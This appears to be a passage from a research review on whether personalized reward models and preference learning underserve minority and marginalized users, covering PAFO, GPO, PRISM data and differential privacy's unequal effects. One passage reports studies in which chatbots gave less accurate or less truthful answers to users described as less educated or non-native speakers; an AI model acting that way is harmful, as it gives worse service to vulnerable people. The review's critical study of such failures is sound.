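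The minority's accuracy is 23 points lower with GPO than with the generic model, while the majority's is 1 point higher. GPO therefore underserves these users in absolute terms, relative to the majority, and relative to the generic model. However, some of the 23-point gap could come from a difference in architecture, since GPO uses a separate small transformer while the generic model is a language model with a scoring layer.

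We can calculate from the design of the DSP pairs how a model that ignored differences between users would score. Each pair sets an answer in the user's favourite style against one of the other four versions, chosen at random. A model that had learned only how popular each style is would rank academic answers first, business answers second and the three rare styles equally. For a user who prefers literary answers, it would choose wrongly against the academic and business versions and correctly half the time against the other two, for an accuracy of 25%. For the majority, its accuracy would be about 93%. If it followed popularity on 70% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, the figures would be about 33% and 80%. The generic model, VPL and GPO all score close to these last two figures, so VPL and GPO appear to have learned almost nothing about individual users on this benchmark.

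P-RLHF did much better on both benchmarks. Compared with the generic model, it raised accuracy for minority users by 14 points on Personal-LLM and 38 points on DSP, while accuracy for majority users changed by less than 2 points. Statistical theory predicts this pattern for a method that learns individual preferences.

P-RLHF still made striking mistakes. One simulated DSP user who likes literary answers asked for three things a person needs for a successful job hunt, and one of the two answers was a poem. P-RLHF scored the poem 3.77 points below the other answer, which implies a 2% chance that this user would choose it, although the user was designed to always choose it.

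### Rare tastes or too few examples

Zhao, Ni and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results: common preferences dominate training because more examples support them, and some users supply fewer or noisier pairs than others. Their experiment tests only the first explanation. According to the appendix, every simulated user has 20 training pairs, whether in the minority or the majority, and the choices contain no noise. The minority has fewer pairs in total, 300 against 1,700 on Personal-LLM, only because it has fewer members.

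One of their additional tests suggests that the number of examples was not the main problem. They continued training the P-RLHF model on the minority's pairs alone. Minority accuracy rose from 70.33% to 86.67% on Personal-LLM and from 69.67% to 82.73% on DSP, where it exceeded P-RLHF's accuracy for the majority. The minority's 300 Personal-LLM pairs were already in the original training data and contained enough information to predict these users well, but the shared model did not make full use of it while also fitting everyone else.

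Twenty pairs may still be too few for someone whose taste nobody shares. If each reward model has about ten near-copies, the 15 minority users probably represent only two or three distinct tastes, so data from one can help the model fit another. A user with a unique preference would not have that help, and neither study tests such a user with only a few examples.

To separate the effect of having a rare taste from that of having little data, an experiment would have to vary both. For instance, it could give some users with a common taste 5 pairs and others 50, and do the same for users with a rare taste.

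### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies contradict each other less than their headline claims suggest, because their results are similar for two of the three personalization methods they share. VPL did not help the minority in either study. It matched the generic model for user 8 and fell 6 points below it in the PAFO experiment. P-RLHF helped the minority in both, by 22 points and 14 points, but left it well behind the majority. Dong, Hu and colleagues base their claim that personalization protects minority viewpoints mainly on separate models for each user, which Zhao, Ni and colleagues did not test.

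Only the GPO results conflict. In one study, GPO raised accuracy for the minority user by 46 points over the generic model, and in the other it lowered minority accuracy by 23 points. The rarity of the preference is unlikely to explain this, since one user in eight is 12.5% of the population, close to PAFO's 15%. The studies differ in the amount of data per user, the underlying language model and the choice of pairs, but neither tests which of these matters.

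Another possibility is that GPO is simply erratic. In both studies it pushed some users below 50%, but the affected users differed. Dong, Hu and colleagues seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. In their summary of the methods, they credit only separate models and P-RLHF with fairness to minority users, even though GPO reached 81% for user 8.

GPO's high average accuracy for newcomers does not rule out low accuracy for a minority, like that in the PAFO experiment. There, GPO's accuracy was 88.82% for the 85 majority users and 34.00% for the 15 minority users, which averages to 80.6% over all 100. That is close to the 83% it averaged for newcomers with 30 pairs.

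### PAFO's remedy

PAFO, short for Pareto Fairness Optimization, tries to raise minority accuracy without lowering majority accuracy. It starts from P-RLHF, with some of the user's past choices added to the prompt, and has four steps:

1. Train one personalized model on everybody's pairs. Since the majority dominates these data, this model serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Make a copy and continue training it on the minority's pairs only. The result is the minority's specialist. If there are several minority groups, each gets its own.
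3. For every training pair, ask the specialist for that user's group how much higher it scores the preferred answer. This difference is the margin.
4. Start a final model from a minority specialist and train it on everybody's pairs, both to predict the recorded choices and to reproduce the specialists' margins.

The last step is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of others. A recorded choice shows only which answer the user preferred, but a margin also includes the specialist's estimate of how clear the preference was. A margin of 2 becomes a target probability of 88%. Because each pair's target comes from the specialist for that user's group, the majority's specialist doesn't set the wrong targets for minority users. Developers need the group labels only during training and can discard the specialists afterwards.

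| Method | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |
| Reweighting | 73.33% | 90.12% | 72.73% | 76.38% |
| Minority-only training | 86.67% | 74.47% | 82.73% | 49.41% |
| PAFO | 75.00% | 91.06% | 74.47% | 78.72% |

PAFO improves on P-RLHF for both groups on both benchmarks, but most of the benefit disappears without the right specialist for each user. When the majority's specialist supplied the margins for everyone, minority accuracy was only 71.33% on Personal-LLM and 69.60% on DSP.

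PAFO's advantage over reweighting, which simply makes each minority pair count for more in training, is less certain. On Personal-LLM, PAFO's 75.00% and reweighting's 73.33% differ by 5 pairs out of 300, and the published results have no error bars. The DSP comparison is stronger, particularly for the majority, where PAFO is 2.3 points ahead on 8,500 test pairs. But the researchers tried only weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for minority pairs. With a weight of 1.3, a minority with 15% of the data has about 19% of the influence; equal influence for the two groups would take a weight of about 5.7. Among the weights that improved fairness, they also chose the one with the best majority accuracy. A stronger weight might have helped the minority more, while hurting the majority more.

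PAFO also leaves much of the possible gain unrealized. On Personal-LLM, the minority specialist beats P-RLHF by 16 points for minority users, but PAFO keeps fewer than 5 of those points, and on DSP it keeps about 5 of 13. Keeping both specialists instead and sending each user to the right one would give 86.67% for the minority and 89.29% for the majority on Personal-LLM.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues reject separate models because of the cost of storing and running them and because a developer often does not know a user's group when the model is in use. The second reason doesn't apply to the users in their experiment, who all appear in the training data. The researchers had already computed each user's group, and PAFO needs the user's ID anyway to look up the learned embedding. The second reason would apply to new users, but the experiment includes none, and they would have no learned embedding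 either.

### Other attempts from 2026

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) proposes PA-RLHF, which clusters people by the answers they prefer and trains a separate reward model for each cluster. In a small simulation with 60 raters and 971 comparisons, overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%. The two groups the paper calls minorities gained 28 and 33 points, and the majority gained 7. But all three groups have 20 raters, so the minorities are no smaller than the majority. The experiment is therefore better evidence that averaging opposed preferences fails in general than that it fails small groups in particular. The simulated raters follow their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time, which makes them more realistic than the perfectly consistent users of Personal-LLM.

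*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) presents P-GRPO, which changes the later stage where the language model learns from the scores. The usual method, GRPO, generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above their average. P-GRPO instead compares each answer's score with the running average for the user's cluster, so a decent score still counts as progress for a cluster whose preferences are hard to satisfy.

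Its main test uses film ratings from about 6,000 real people, grouped into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation. A model has to pick the next film each person watched. Accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.7%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters fell from 12.5 points to 11.3. VPL was nearly as accurate but had a gap of 23.2 points. The gap fell to 6.9 points with 20 clusters but rose to 26.9 with 50. Wang, Peters and colleagues attribute the increase to clusters with too little data. Some of it may also be noise, since the best and worst of 50 small clusters will differ more by chance than the best and worst of ten large ones.

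*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta Reward Modeling, which, like LoRe, represents each user by weights on a few shared reward functions. It learns starting weights that need only one small adjustment to fit a new user well, and it gives more influence in training to users whom the model predicts badly. In a test on real people's choices from PRISM, it predicted 64.9% of new users' choices, against 64.2% for a generic model. For the worst-served tenth of new users, accuracy was 37.9%, and the extra emphasis on badly predicted users accounted for only 0.7 points of that.

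The 37.9% and GPO's 34% in the PAFO experiment measure different things. Zhao, Ni and colleagues defined their minority by its preferences, before they measured any accuracy. The worst-served tenth is whoever scored lowest, including people who were merely unlucky. If the model had a true accuracy of 65% for everyone and each person had ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%. So this result on its own is not evidence that anyone on PRISM has a preference that the model gets backwards.

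### Consistency and social groups

The simulated users in Personal-LLM and DSP never contradict themselves, so they score 1 for consistency. Dong, Hu and colleagues estimate that real people probably score no higher than 0.9. This inconsistency affects both training and measurement. Twenty choices from a real person contain less information than twenty from a simulated one, so results like the minority specialist's 86.67% probably overstate what so few pairs can achieve.

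Noise in the test pairs also makes the measured gap between groups smaller. If every user made the opposite choice one time in ten, GPO's accuracy would rise from 34% to 37% for the minority and fall from 89% to 81% for the majority. The gap would shrink from 55 points to 44 even though the model had not changed. A study of real people could therefore find a smaller gap than these simulations do, even if the model served the minority just as badly.

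Simulated users also belong to no social group. Zollo and colleagues deliberately left out race and gender because they consider it reductive to infer a person's preferences from such attributes. They also say that their users are not meant to represent human behaviour faithfully. As a check, they gave their simulated population survey questions and compared its answers with those of Americans. For 59 of 60 demographic groups, its answers were a closer match than those of several older language models. But they compared each group with the whole simulated population, so the results do not link any simulated user to a group.

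In DSP, the researchers chose which tastes would be rare, and one of the three was a liking for plain answers. In Personal-LLM, a minority user is close to a copy of one unusual reward model and has no language, religion or income. These experiments can show that a method fails people because few others share their taste, but finding out whether those people belong to marginalized groups requires data from real people.

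## Evidence from real people and from systems in use

Little research on real people has measured whether personalizing AI from few examples fails marginalized groups. The available datasets include only a handful of people from the smallest groups, and most tests of personalization report averages across users. The most detailed results by demographic group come from models that are not personalized, where accuracy does not simply fall as social disadvantage rises.

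### Who is in the data

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 crowdworkers born in 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two had to be about the person's values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. At the start of each conversation, up to four of 21 language models answered, and the participant rated every answer. Some participants completed only the opening survey, so the dataset contains 8,011 conversations from 1,396 people.

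In the United States and Britain, the researchers used samples matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they set quotas so that countries with many crowdworkers would not dominate their regions. Even so, 65% of participants are white, 42% were born in the United States or Britain, and 99% of the text is in English. The table below lists some of the groups. The last column assumes that people in each group averaged 5.3 chatbot conversations, the same as participants overall.

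| Group in PRISM | People | Estimated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| White | 969 | 5,200 |
| Black or African | 122 | 650 |
| Muslim | 31 | 166 |
| Non-binary | 21 | 112 |
| Middle Eastern or Arab | 14 | 75 |
| Buddhist | 12 | 64 |
| Indigenous | 8 | 43 |

Each conversation yields up to six preference pairs from the four opening answers, plus one from each later exchange. The eight Indigenous participants may therefore supply as many as 360 pairs, enough to fit a method that learns from few examples. But pairs from the same four answers overlap, each person chose different topics, and the label "Indigenous" covers peoples who may have little in common.

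Some national groups are even smaller, and 23 birth countries have only one participant each. Merging them creates other problems. Of the 50 participants born in the Middle East, 47 come from Israel, so a result for that region is almost no evidence about Arab countries. In their own analyses, Kirk and colleagues put Indigenous and Arab participants together under "Other", and they acknowledge that they have too little data to test such small groups. They did not ask participants about disability.

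*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, reports a median of 26 conversations per annotator, compared with 6 in PRISM. Two-thirds of the dataset's comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's choices on the same question.

Language models tend to give similar answers to the same prompt, and choices between similar answers reveal little about unusual preferences, however many people are recruited. Someone who wants advice grounded in a religious tradition, for example, cannot express this if all the candidate answers are secular. The Community Alignment dataset therefore uses a sampling method designed to produce candidates that differ from one another. But it covers only five countries, so it leaves out most of the world's small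 language communities.

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA contain survey results instead of ratings of chatbot answers. OpinionQA uses the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans, and GlobalOpinionQA uses international polls. Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on 500 questions and 22 groups from OpinionQA, and on 2,554 questions and 14 of the 138 countries in GlobalOpinionQA.

The 15 examples GPO received from American Hindus were 15 questions, each with answers already averaged over all the Hindus Pew had polled. The group had few examples only because the researchers withheld the rest. For a group with few respondents, the averages are also uncertain. If 50 people answered a question and split evenly, the standard error would be 7 percentage points, but GPO's training treats the recorded shares as exact. The 22 groups include Hindus, Muslims and Jews, but not disabled or Indigenous people.

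### Few-example predictions for survey groups

Zhao and colleagues measured how closely GPO's predicted shares matched a group's real answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On OpinionQA, with 15 example questions from each new group, GPO averaged 0.92 after training on 40% of the groups and 0.95 after training on 80%. Across both language models they tried, GPO scored 7.1% higher than the next best method on OpinionQA and 8.4% higher on GlobalOpinionQA.

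These scores are averages over the test groups, with no breakdown by group. Training on 80% of the 22 groups leaves only four or five for testing. An average of 0.946 over four groups could mean that each scored 0.946, or that three scored 0.99 and the fourth 0.81.

The score is also lenient. For questions with ordered answers, it measures how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones, as a share of the greatest possible distance. Suppose 60% of a group answer "a fair amount" and 40% answer "not much" on a four-option scale. A model that predicts the reverse gets the group's majority opinion wrong but still scores 0.93.

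Zhao and colleagues report a few results for individual groups. For Nigeria, GPO's predictions improved with fewer than ten example questions, and on a question about climate change its predictions moved towards the answers Hindus gave. A small or non-Western group can therefore benefit from few-example adaptation, but a few illustrations don't show how often this happens.

In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) measured differences between groups. They trained GPO by federated learning, in which each group's data stay on its own machine and only model updates are shared. On groups that the model had not trained on, the fairness index was close to 1, where 1 means that every group has the same score.

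The index is 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. Because c is squared, moderate differences between groups barely change the index. If five groups scored 0.85 and a sixth scored 0.60, it would still be 0.99. A value near 1 rules out very large, widespread disparities, but one group could still get much worse predictions than the rest. The training method also gives each group influence in proportion to its number of examples, which would put groups with little data at a disadvantage.

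### Which groups do generic reward models match?

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) covers differences between groups more fully, though for generic reward models. Yang had seven open reward models score every possible answer to 493 OpinionQA questions, then converted the scores into shares that add up to 100% so they could be compared with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

The seven models ranked the groups in a similar order. Their rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.67, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Agreement was strongest for income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80). It was weak for ethnic groups (0.30) and almost absent for citizenship (0.05). If citizenship has only two groups, the average would be 0.05 if five models ranked one group first and two ranked the other first.

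The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and people with incomes below $30,000 also ranked well, so the ranking does not simply follow disadvantage. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked poorly. The models agreed only weakly on how ethnic groups rank, which suggests that no ethnic group comes last with every model.

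The ranking may partly reflect how divided each group is. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would predict equal shares for each answer, so it would match evenly divided groups best and groups with a strong consensus worst. Several such models would rank the groups in the same order without favouring anyone's views. People with extreme political views probably agree with one another on many questions, which would lower their rank under any model with fairly even scores. The correlation of 0.67 is therefore weaker evidence of a shared political or social bias than it appears.

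Results differed more between reward models than between groups. On PRISM, the match with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 for one model to 0.93 for another. How well a group is served may therefore depend more on which reward model a developer picks than on where the group ranks.

Yang also used BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. In one example, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the model must say who probably planted the bomb. The text sometimes gives the answer; when it doesn't, the only correct response is that nobody can tell. All seven reward models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups, such as women and Hispanic people. This is a fault in how the models judge statements about disabled people, but the test did not measure how well they predict what disabled people prefer.

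### Telling the model who the user is

A developer can personalize a model without any examples by telling it which group a user belongs to. Yang tested three kinds of prompt for this: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about the person's background with its answer filled in. The prompts had only small effects on how well the reward models matched the group, and most models did better without them.

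On a test that pairs stereotyped sentences with sentences that contradict the stereotype, the prompts made two reward models more likely to prefer the stereotyped sentences and a third less likely. Naming a group can lead a model to draw on what it has learned about that group from other people, including their prejudices.

Zhao and colleagues got a similar result with GPO. Adding a description of the group to its example answers lowered the match by one to two points. They suspect that GPO's small transformer lacks the world knowledge needed to interpret a description of an unfamiliar group. It can use the group's own answers without that knowledge.

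Neither study reports whether the prompts helped large groups more than small ones. No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how well persona prompts or few-example methods work for larger groups with how well they work for Indigenous people, disabled people or speakers of minority languages.

### How much do demographic labels explain?

Results like these support an objection to looking for gaps between groups at all. If demographic labels only weakly predict what an individual prefers, people in a marginalized group may want much the same answers as everyone else, and any gap in accuracy will be small.

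Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM data to test whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and birth region predict which topics people raise. After accounting for the type of conversation, 11% of the associations were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Identity therefore predicts some topics, but people from different backgrounds also raise many of the same ones. In 84% of the clusters of similar prompts, the mix of backgrounds was at least as diverse as random sampling would produce. In an experiment by Eldagla and colleagues, a PRISM user's own weights predicted their choices no better than a stranger's weights did, which also suggests overlap between users.

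Some apparent group differences in PRISM may be noise. Mistral-7b ranks seven places higher among African participants than overall, and llama-7b ranks seven places lower among Asian participants. But the dataset has only 118 participants born in Africa and 60 born in Asia, and Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people gave very unstable rankings of the top ten models.

However, a weak average effect can hide a large effect on particular topics. Suppose a reward model orders 70% of a group's pairs correctly on most subjects but only 30% on those where the group disagrees with everyone else. If those subjects make up 5% of the test, overall accuracy is 68%, and the group appears to lose only 2 points.

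Groups also differ in what they choose to talk about. Women and non-binary participants in PRISM raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. The subjects a group most wants to discuss may well be the ones on which it differs from others. If the group in the example raises its contested subjects in 20% of its conversations, accuracy in actual use falls to 62%. A test that gives every group the same prompts would not measure this drop.

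Kirk and colleagues also found that a minority can lose when the population as a whole gains. They simulated panels of Americans that each picked one language model for everybody. Compared with representative panels of 100 people, panels of 100 white people tended to choose models that suited the population better overall but left non-white people worse off. The simulations were about choosing a generic model rather than personalizing one, but they show that ethnic groups in PRISM differ enough for the choice of raters to affect them.

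So the objection is a good reason not to assume that every demographic group has its own taste, but groups are still worth measuring.

### Disagreement inside a group

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, studied disagreement within single countries. They took the shares of people in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa who gave each answer in GlobalOpinionQA, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write short dialogues expressing those opinions. The dialogues are synthetic, but the division of opinion comes from real surveys.

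When the preferred answer in a pair expressed one of the least common opinions, the model trained with ordinary DPO scored it below the rejected answer, and the gap grew as training went on. For the most common opinions, training worked as intended. This is the pooling bias that statistical theory predicts, but here it arises within one country's data.

Their alternative, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), has the model first pick an opinion, with probabilities trained to match the share of people in the country who hold each one, and then write an answer that expresses it. Preference pairs affect only the second step, once the opinion is set, so people who disagree no longer pull the same score in opposite directions.

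The table shows results for Pythia-2.8B, the larger of the two trained models. It gives the distance between the model's opinions and the country's, where zero is a perfect match. Supervised fine-tuning here means training the model to imitate the example answers.

| Country | Training pairs | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 176,905 | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
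| Pakistan | 80,364 | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 54,896 | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

With GDPO, the match is slightly worse for the countries with less data, but the training method affects it much more than the country does. All three countries have far more data than few-example personalization would use.

A model that matches the spread of opinion does not necessarily serve each person well. On one question about the European Union's climate policy, 56% of respondents said the EU was doing a somewhat good job and 8% said it was doing a very bad one. A model that always gave the most common answer would match the views of 56% of people. A model that matched the shares exactly would match a randomly chosen person's view only 38% of the time, because it would often give an answer that someone else chose. Those in the 8% would see their own view in 8% of answers instead of none.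 That may be useful in a simulated survey or a summary of public opinion, but a person with a rare view would be better served by a model that learned it from that person's own choices. GDPO also needs a separate model for each group, which is impractical when groups are numerous and small.

### Minorities defined by their behaviour

Because labels are unreliable, some researchers define a minority by how its members behave. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) uses 1,300 conversations in which people seeking emotional support rated their supporter's messages from one to five stars. It classes users who gave four or five stars more than 60% of the time as the majority, and the rest, who account for 18.6% of conversations, as the minority.

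A fine-tuned language model had to predict whether each rating would be high or low. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.84 for the majority and 0.28 for the minority. Most of this gap arises because the majority gave high ratings more than nine times in ten, and the minority only about four times in ten. A model that always predicted a high rating would score about 0.9 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority. The actual results were close to this, because the model had mostly learned that people tend to be satisfied.

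Fu and colleagues then trained two models and assigned each user to the one that better predicted that user's conversations. The minority's score rose to 0.61 and the majority's to 0.89. These scores are probably somewhat optimistic because they come from the best training round, as measured on the same validation data. In another version of the system, the majority's model identified almost no low ratings (F1 score of 0.00). Part of the improvement seems to come from sorting people into the generally pleased and the generally displeased, which falls far short of learning what each person wants.

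Fu and colleagues also divided both groups into smaller clusters. Within the minority, some clusters of two to four users scored 0.00 and others scored 1.00. These scores are weak evidence about any one cluster because each has so few users, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model some minority subgroups well.

The experiment can't show whether any social group gets worse predictions, because it defines the minority by ratings alone. A low rating might reflect unusual taste or bad advice from the supporter.

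### Recommender systems

Recommender systems have personalized from sparse data for much longer than chatbots have. Many predict what a person will like from a few ratings and the behaviour of similar people, as few-example personalization does.

Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All the Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, compared the accuracy of film and music recommendations for men and women and for different age groups, and found differences in both domains. Larger groups sometimes got better recommendations, but not always, so group size alone did not explain how well the algorithms served each group.

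Rare tastes have a clearer effect. In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2020) divided 3,000 Last.fm users into three groups of 1,000 by how mainstream their listening was. The recommendation algorithms served the least mainstream group worst. Since the groups were the same size, group size cannot explain the difference. The result agrees with the PAFO experiment on simulated users.

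The comparison with chatbots has limits. In both recommender studies, the researchers ran standard algorithms on recorded data and did not audit the recommendations that a company showed its users. A recommender also chooses from a fixed catalogue, whereas a language model can write a new answer, so a chatbot has more ways to satisfy an unusual taste if it can learn what that taste is.

### Chatbots that know something about the user

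People reveal information about themselves through how they write, what they mention and what a chatbot stores from earlier conversations. Several studies have tested whether this information changes the quality of the chatbot's answers, but none of them fits a model to recorded preferences.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on texts in African American Language and equivalent texts in mainstream white American English. The models matched human preferences about 4 percentage points less often on the African American Language texts, and they tended to score those texts lower. African American Language has millions of speakers, so this marginalized group is not small, although its language may make up only a small part of the training data.

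Telling a chatbot about a user's background can also lower the quality of its answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three chatbots factual questions along with short biographies of the supposed user. The chatbots tended to be less accurate or less truthful for users described as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States. Because the correct answers did not depend on who was asking, these users would have done better if the chatbots had ignored the biographies. Models newer than those from 2024 may behave differently.

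*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by ChatGPT's developer, is the closest thing to an audit of memory in a deployed chatbot. It tested how ChatGPT's answers changed with the user's name, which the memory feature can store. It compared names associated with men and women, and with Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. Overall answer quality was about the same across groups, and fewer than 1% of the differences between answers reflected a harmful stereotype.

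This finding is reassuring about names, but a name contains far less information than months of stored conversations. The four racial and ethnic groups in the study are also among the largest in the United States. The study did not test whether memory makes answers fit one group's preferences better than another's.

No published audit of a deployed chatbot's personalization appears to break its results down by group size. Companies with hundreds of millions of users have enough conversations to study groups that have only eight people in PRISM, but they would first need a lawful and reliable way to learn who belongs to those groups.

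## Experiments with privacy noise

Recorded preferences can reveal a person's politics, religion or health, so a developer may want to learn from them without exposing anyone. Developers usually do this by adding random noise, either to the data or during training. The noise hides what each person contributed, but it can worsen results more for small groups, because their results depend on fewer contributions. In experiments, this extra harm to small groups ranges from very large to none. Most of the evidence concerns images and census records, and nobody appears to have measured the effect for personalized reward models.

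### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change a published result, such as an average or a trained model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let S be any set of possible results. A randomized procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such D, D′ and S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

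With ε = 1 and δ = 0, changing one record makes any result at most 2.72 times as likely. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. A nonzero δ allows a small chance that this limit fails, often one in 100,000 or less.

When k records change, the limit rises to a factor of e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, three people together can make a result at most 1.35 times as likely, while a thousand people can change its probability almost without restriction. So if only three people in the data share a preference, a model with this guarantee can hardly reflect it. This follows from the definition of the guarantee, so it holds whatever method produces the noise.

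### Noise in averages and in preference labels

Suppose a researcher publishes the share of a group that prefers short answers. In a group of n people, one person can change the share by at most 1/n. The standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2/(nε). For a group that splits about evenly, the sampling error is √(0.25/n).

| People in group | Sampling error | Privacy noise at ε = 1 | Total error |
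|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.052 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.0014 | 0.016 |

Privacy noise raises the total error by about a third for the group of 10 and by less than half a percent for the group of 1,000. Privacy noise and sampling error are equal when the number of people in the group is n = 8/ε², which is 8 at ε = 1 and 800 at ε = 0.1.

Another method, randomized response, adds noise before the developer sees the data. Each person's device reports the true choice with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite choice otherwise. At ε = 1, it keeps 73% of labels and flips 27%. A developer who knows these probabilities can correct for the flips on average, but the corrected estimate is less precise. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, show that n randomized comparisons have an effective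 sample size of

n × ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))²

At ε = 1, 40 comparisons therefore carry about as much information as 8.5 comparisons without noise when a group's choices are split almost evenly. If the group picks the same answer 80% of the time, they carry only as much as about 6.

Randomized response shrinks every group's effective data by the same proportion, but a large group still has enough left. In the earlier example of a minority that chooses answer B 80% of the time, a model that picks the more common answer among five of the minority's choices has an expected accuracy of 77%. Randomizing those five choices at ε = 1 lowers it to 65%. With 500 choices, accuracy would stay almost exactly at the maximum of 80%. The noise neither increases nor reduces pooling bias. It lowers the pooled rate for the majority's answer from 0.77 to 0.62, which is still above half, so a generic model ranks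 the two answers in the same order as before.

### How DP-SGD works

Neural networks usually get their privacy guarantee from DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example, a list of numbers that shows how to change the model's weights to reduce the error on that example. DP-SGD changes the procedure as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of examples and compute each one's gradient separately.
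2. Clip the gradients: if one is longer than a fixed bound C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by the batch size.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error.
5. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop when the total reaches the chosen ε.

Clipping limits the influence of any one example, and the noise hides what influence remains. Clipping mostly affects examples that the model fits badly, since these have the longest gradients. With C = 1, clipping shortens a gradient of length 10 to length 1 but leaves one of length 0.5 unchanged. Clipping also turns the average gradient towards the direction that suits examples the model fits well. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) attributes the unequal effects of privacy to this kind of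 misalignment.

The noise is equally strong for everyone. Common examples can overcome it because a batch contains many of them and their gradients add up, but a batch may contain only two or three examples of a rare kind. Noise and clipping also reinforce each other. If noise keeps the model from learning the rare examples, their gradients stay large, and clipping keeps removing most of what they would contribute.

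### Experiments with uneven groups

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. A model trained the ordinary way recognized 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. One trained with DP-SGD at an ε of about 6 recognized 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s.

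Accuracy on the 8s stayed at 93% with either clipping or noise alone, but fell sharply when both were used. The long gradients of the 8s could overcome the noise if they were not clipped. Clipped gradients could still gradually adjust parts of the model that the other digits did not use, as long as no noise was added. With both, the average gradient for the 8s was still about 110 units long after 60 passes through the data, compared with 11 for the well-represented digits. Longer training did not close the gap. With only 50 images of 8s, the model could not learn the digit at all when ε was below 10.

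The researchers found similar effects on less artificial data. A model trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces when trained privately. A model trained to classify sentiment in 60,000 tweets in standard English and 1,000 in African-American English also lost more accuracy on the African-American English tweets. To speed up training, the researchers had added to 90% of the tweets an emoji that indicated both the sentiment and the dialect group, so this test is weak evidence about dialect itself.

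Their experiment with Reddit posts is closer to personalization. A small language model learned to predict the next word from the posts of 80,000 users, with clipping and noise applied to each user's contribution. The private model tended to predict the most popular words. It did worse than the ordinary model for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and better for people with very small vocabularies. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because popular words account for most correct predictions.

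Xu, Du and Wu (2020) repeated the digit experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* and found a larger gap. Accuracy fell by 0.07 on the 2s and by 0.68 on the 8s. With the full set of 8s, accuracy fell by 0.07 to 0.09 on both digits, so the shortage of examples caused the gap.

However, the size of the gap depended heavily on the training settings. When Xu and colleagues raised the clipping bound from 1 to 5, which leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged, the loss on the 8s shrank from 68 points to 11, while the 2s lost 1.5 points. Much of the 68-point drop therefore came from a clipping bound that was too tight for this task, although the 8s still lost more than the 2s at every setting.

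They also trained models to predict income from two census datasets, Adult and one from the Netherlands. On these datasets, the smaller group did not always lose more accuracy. The table shows how much accuracy each group lost to DP-SGD.

| Dataset | Men | Women | Men's loss | Women's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, original | 30,527 | 14,695 | 7.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Adult, equal numbers | 14,000 | 14,000 | 5.4 points | 1.9 points |
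| Dutch, original | 30,273 | 30,147 | 15.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Dutch, fewer women | 30,000 | 10,000 | 8.6 points | 24.0 points |

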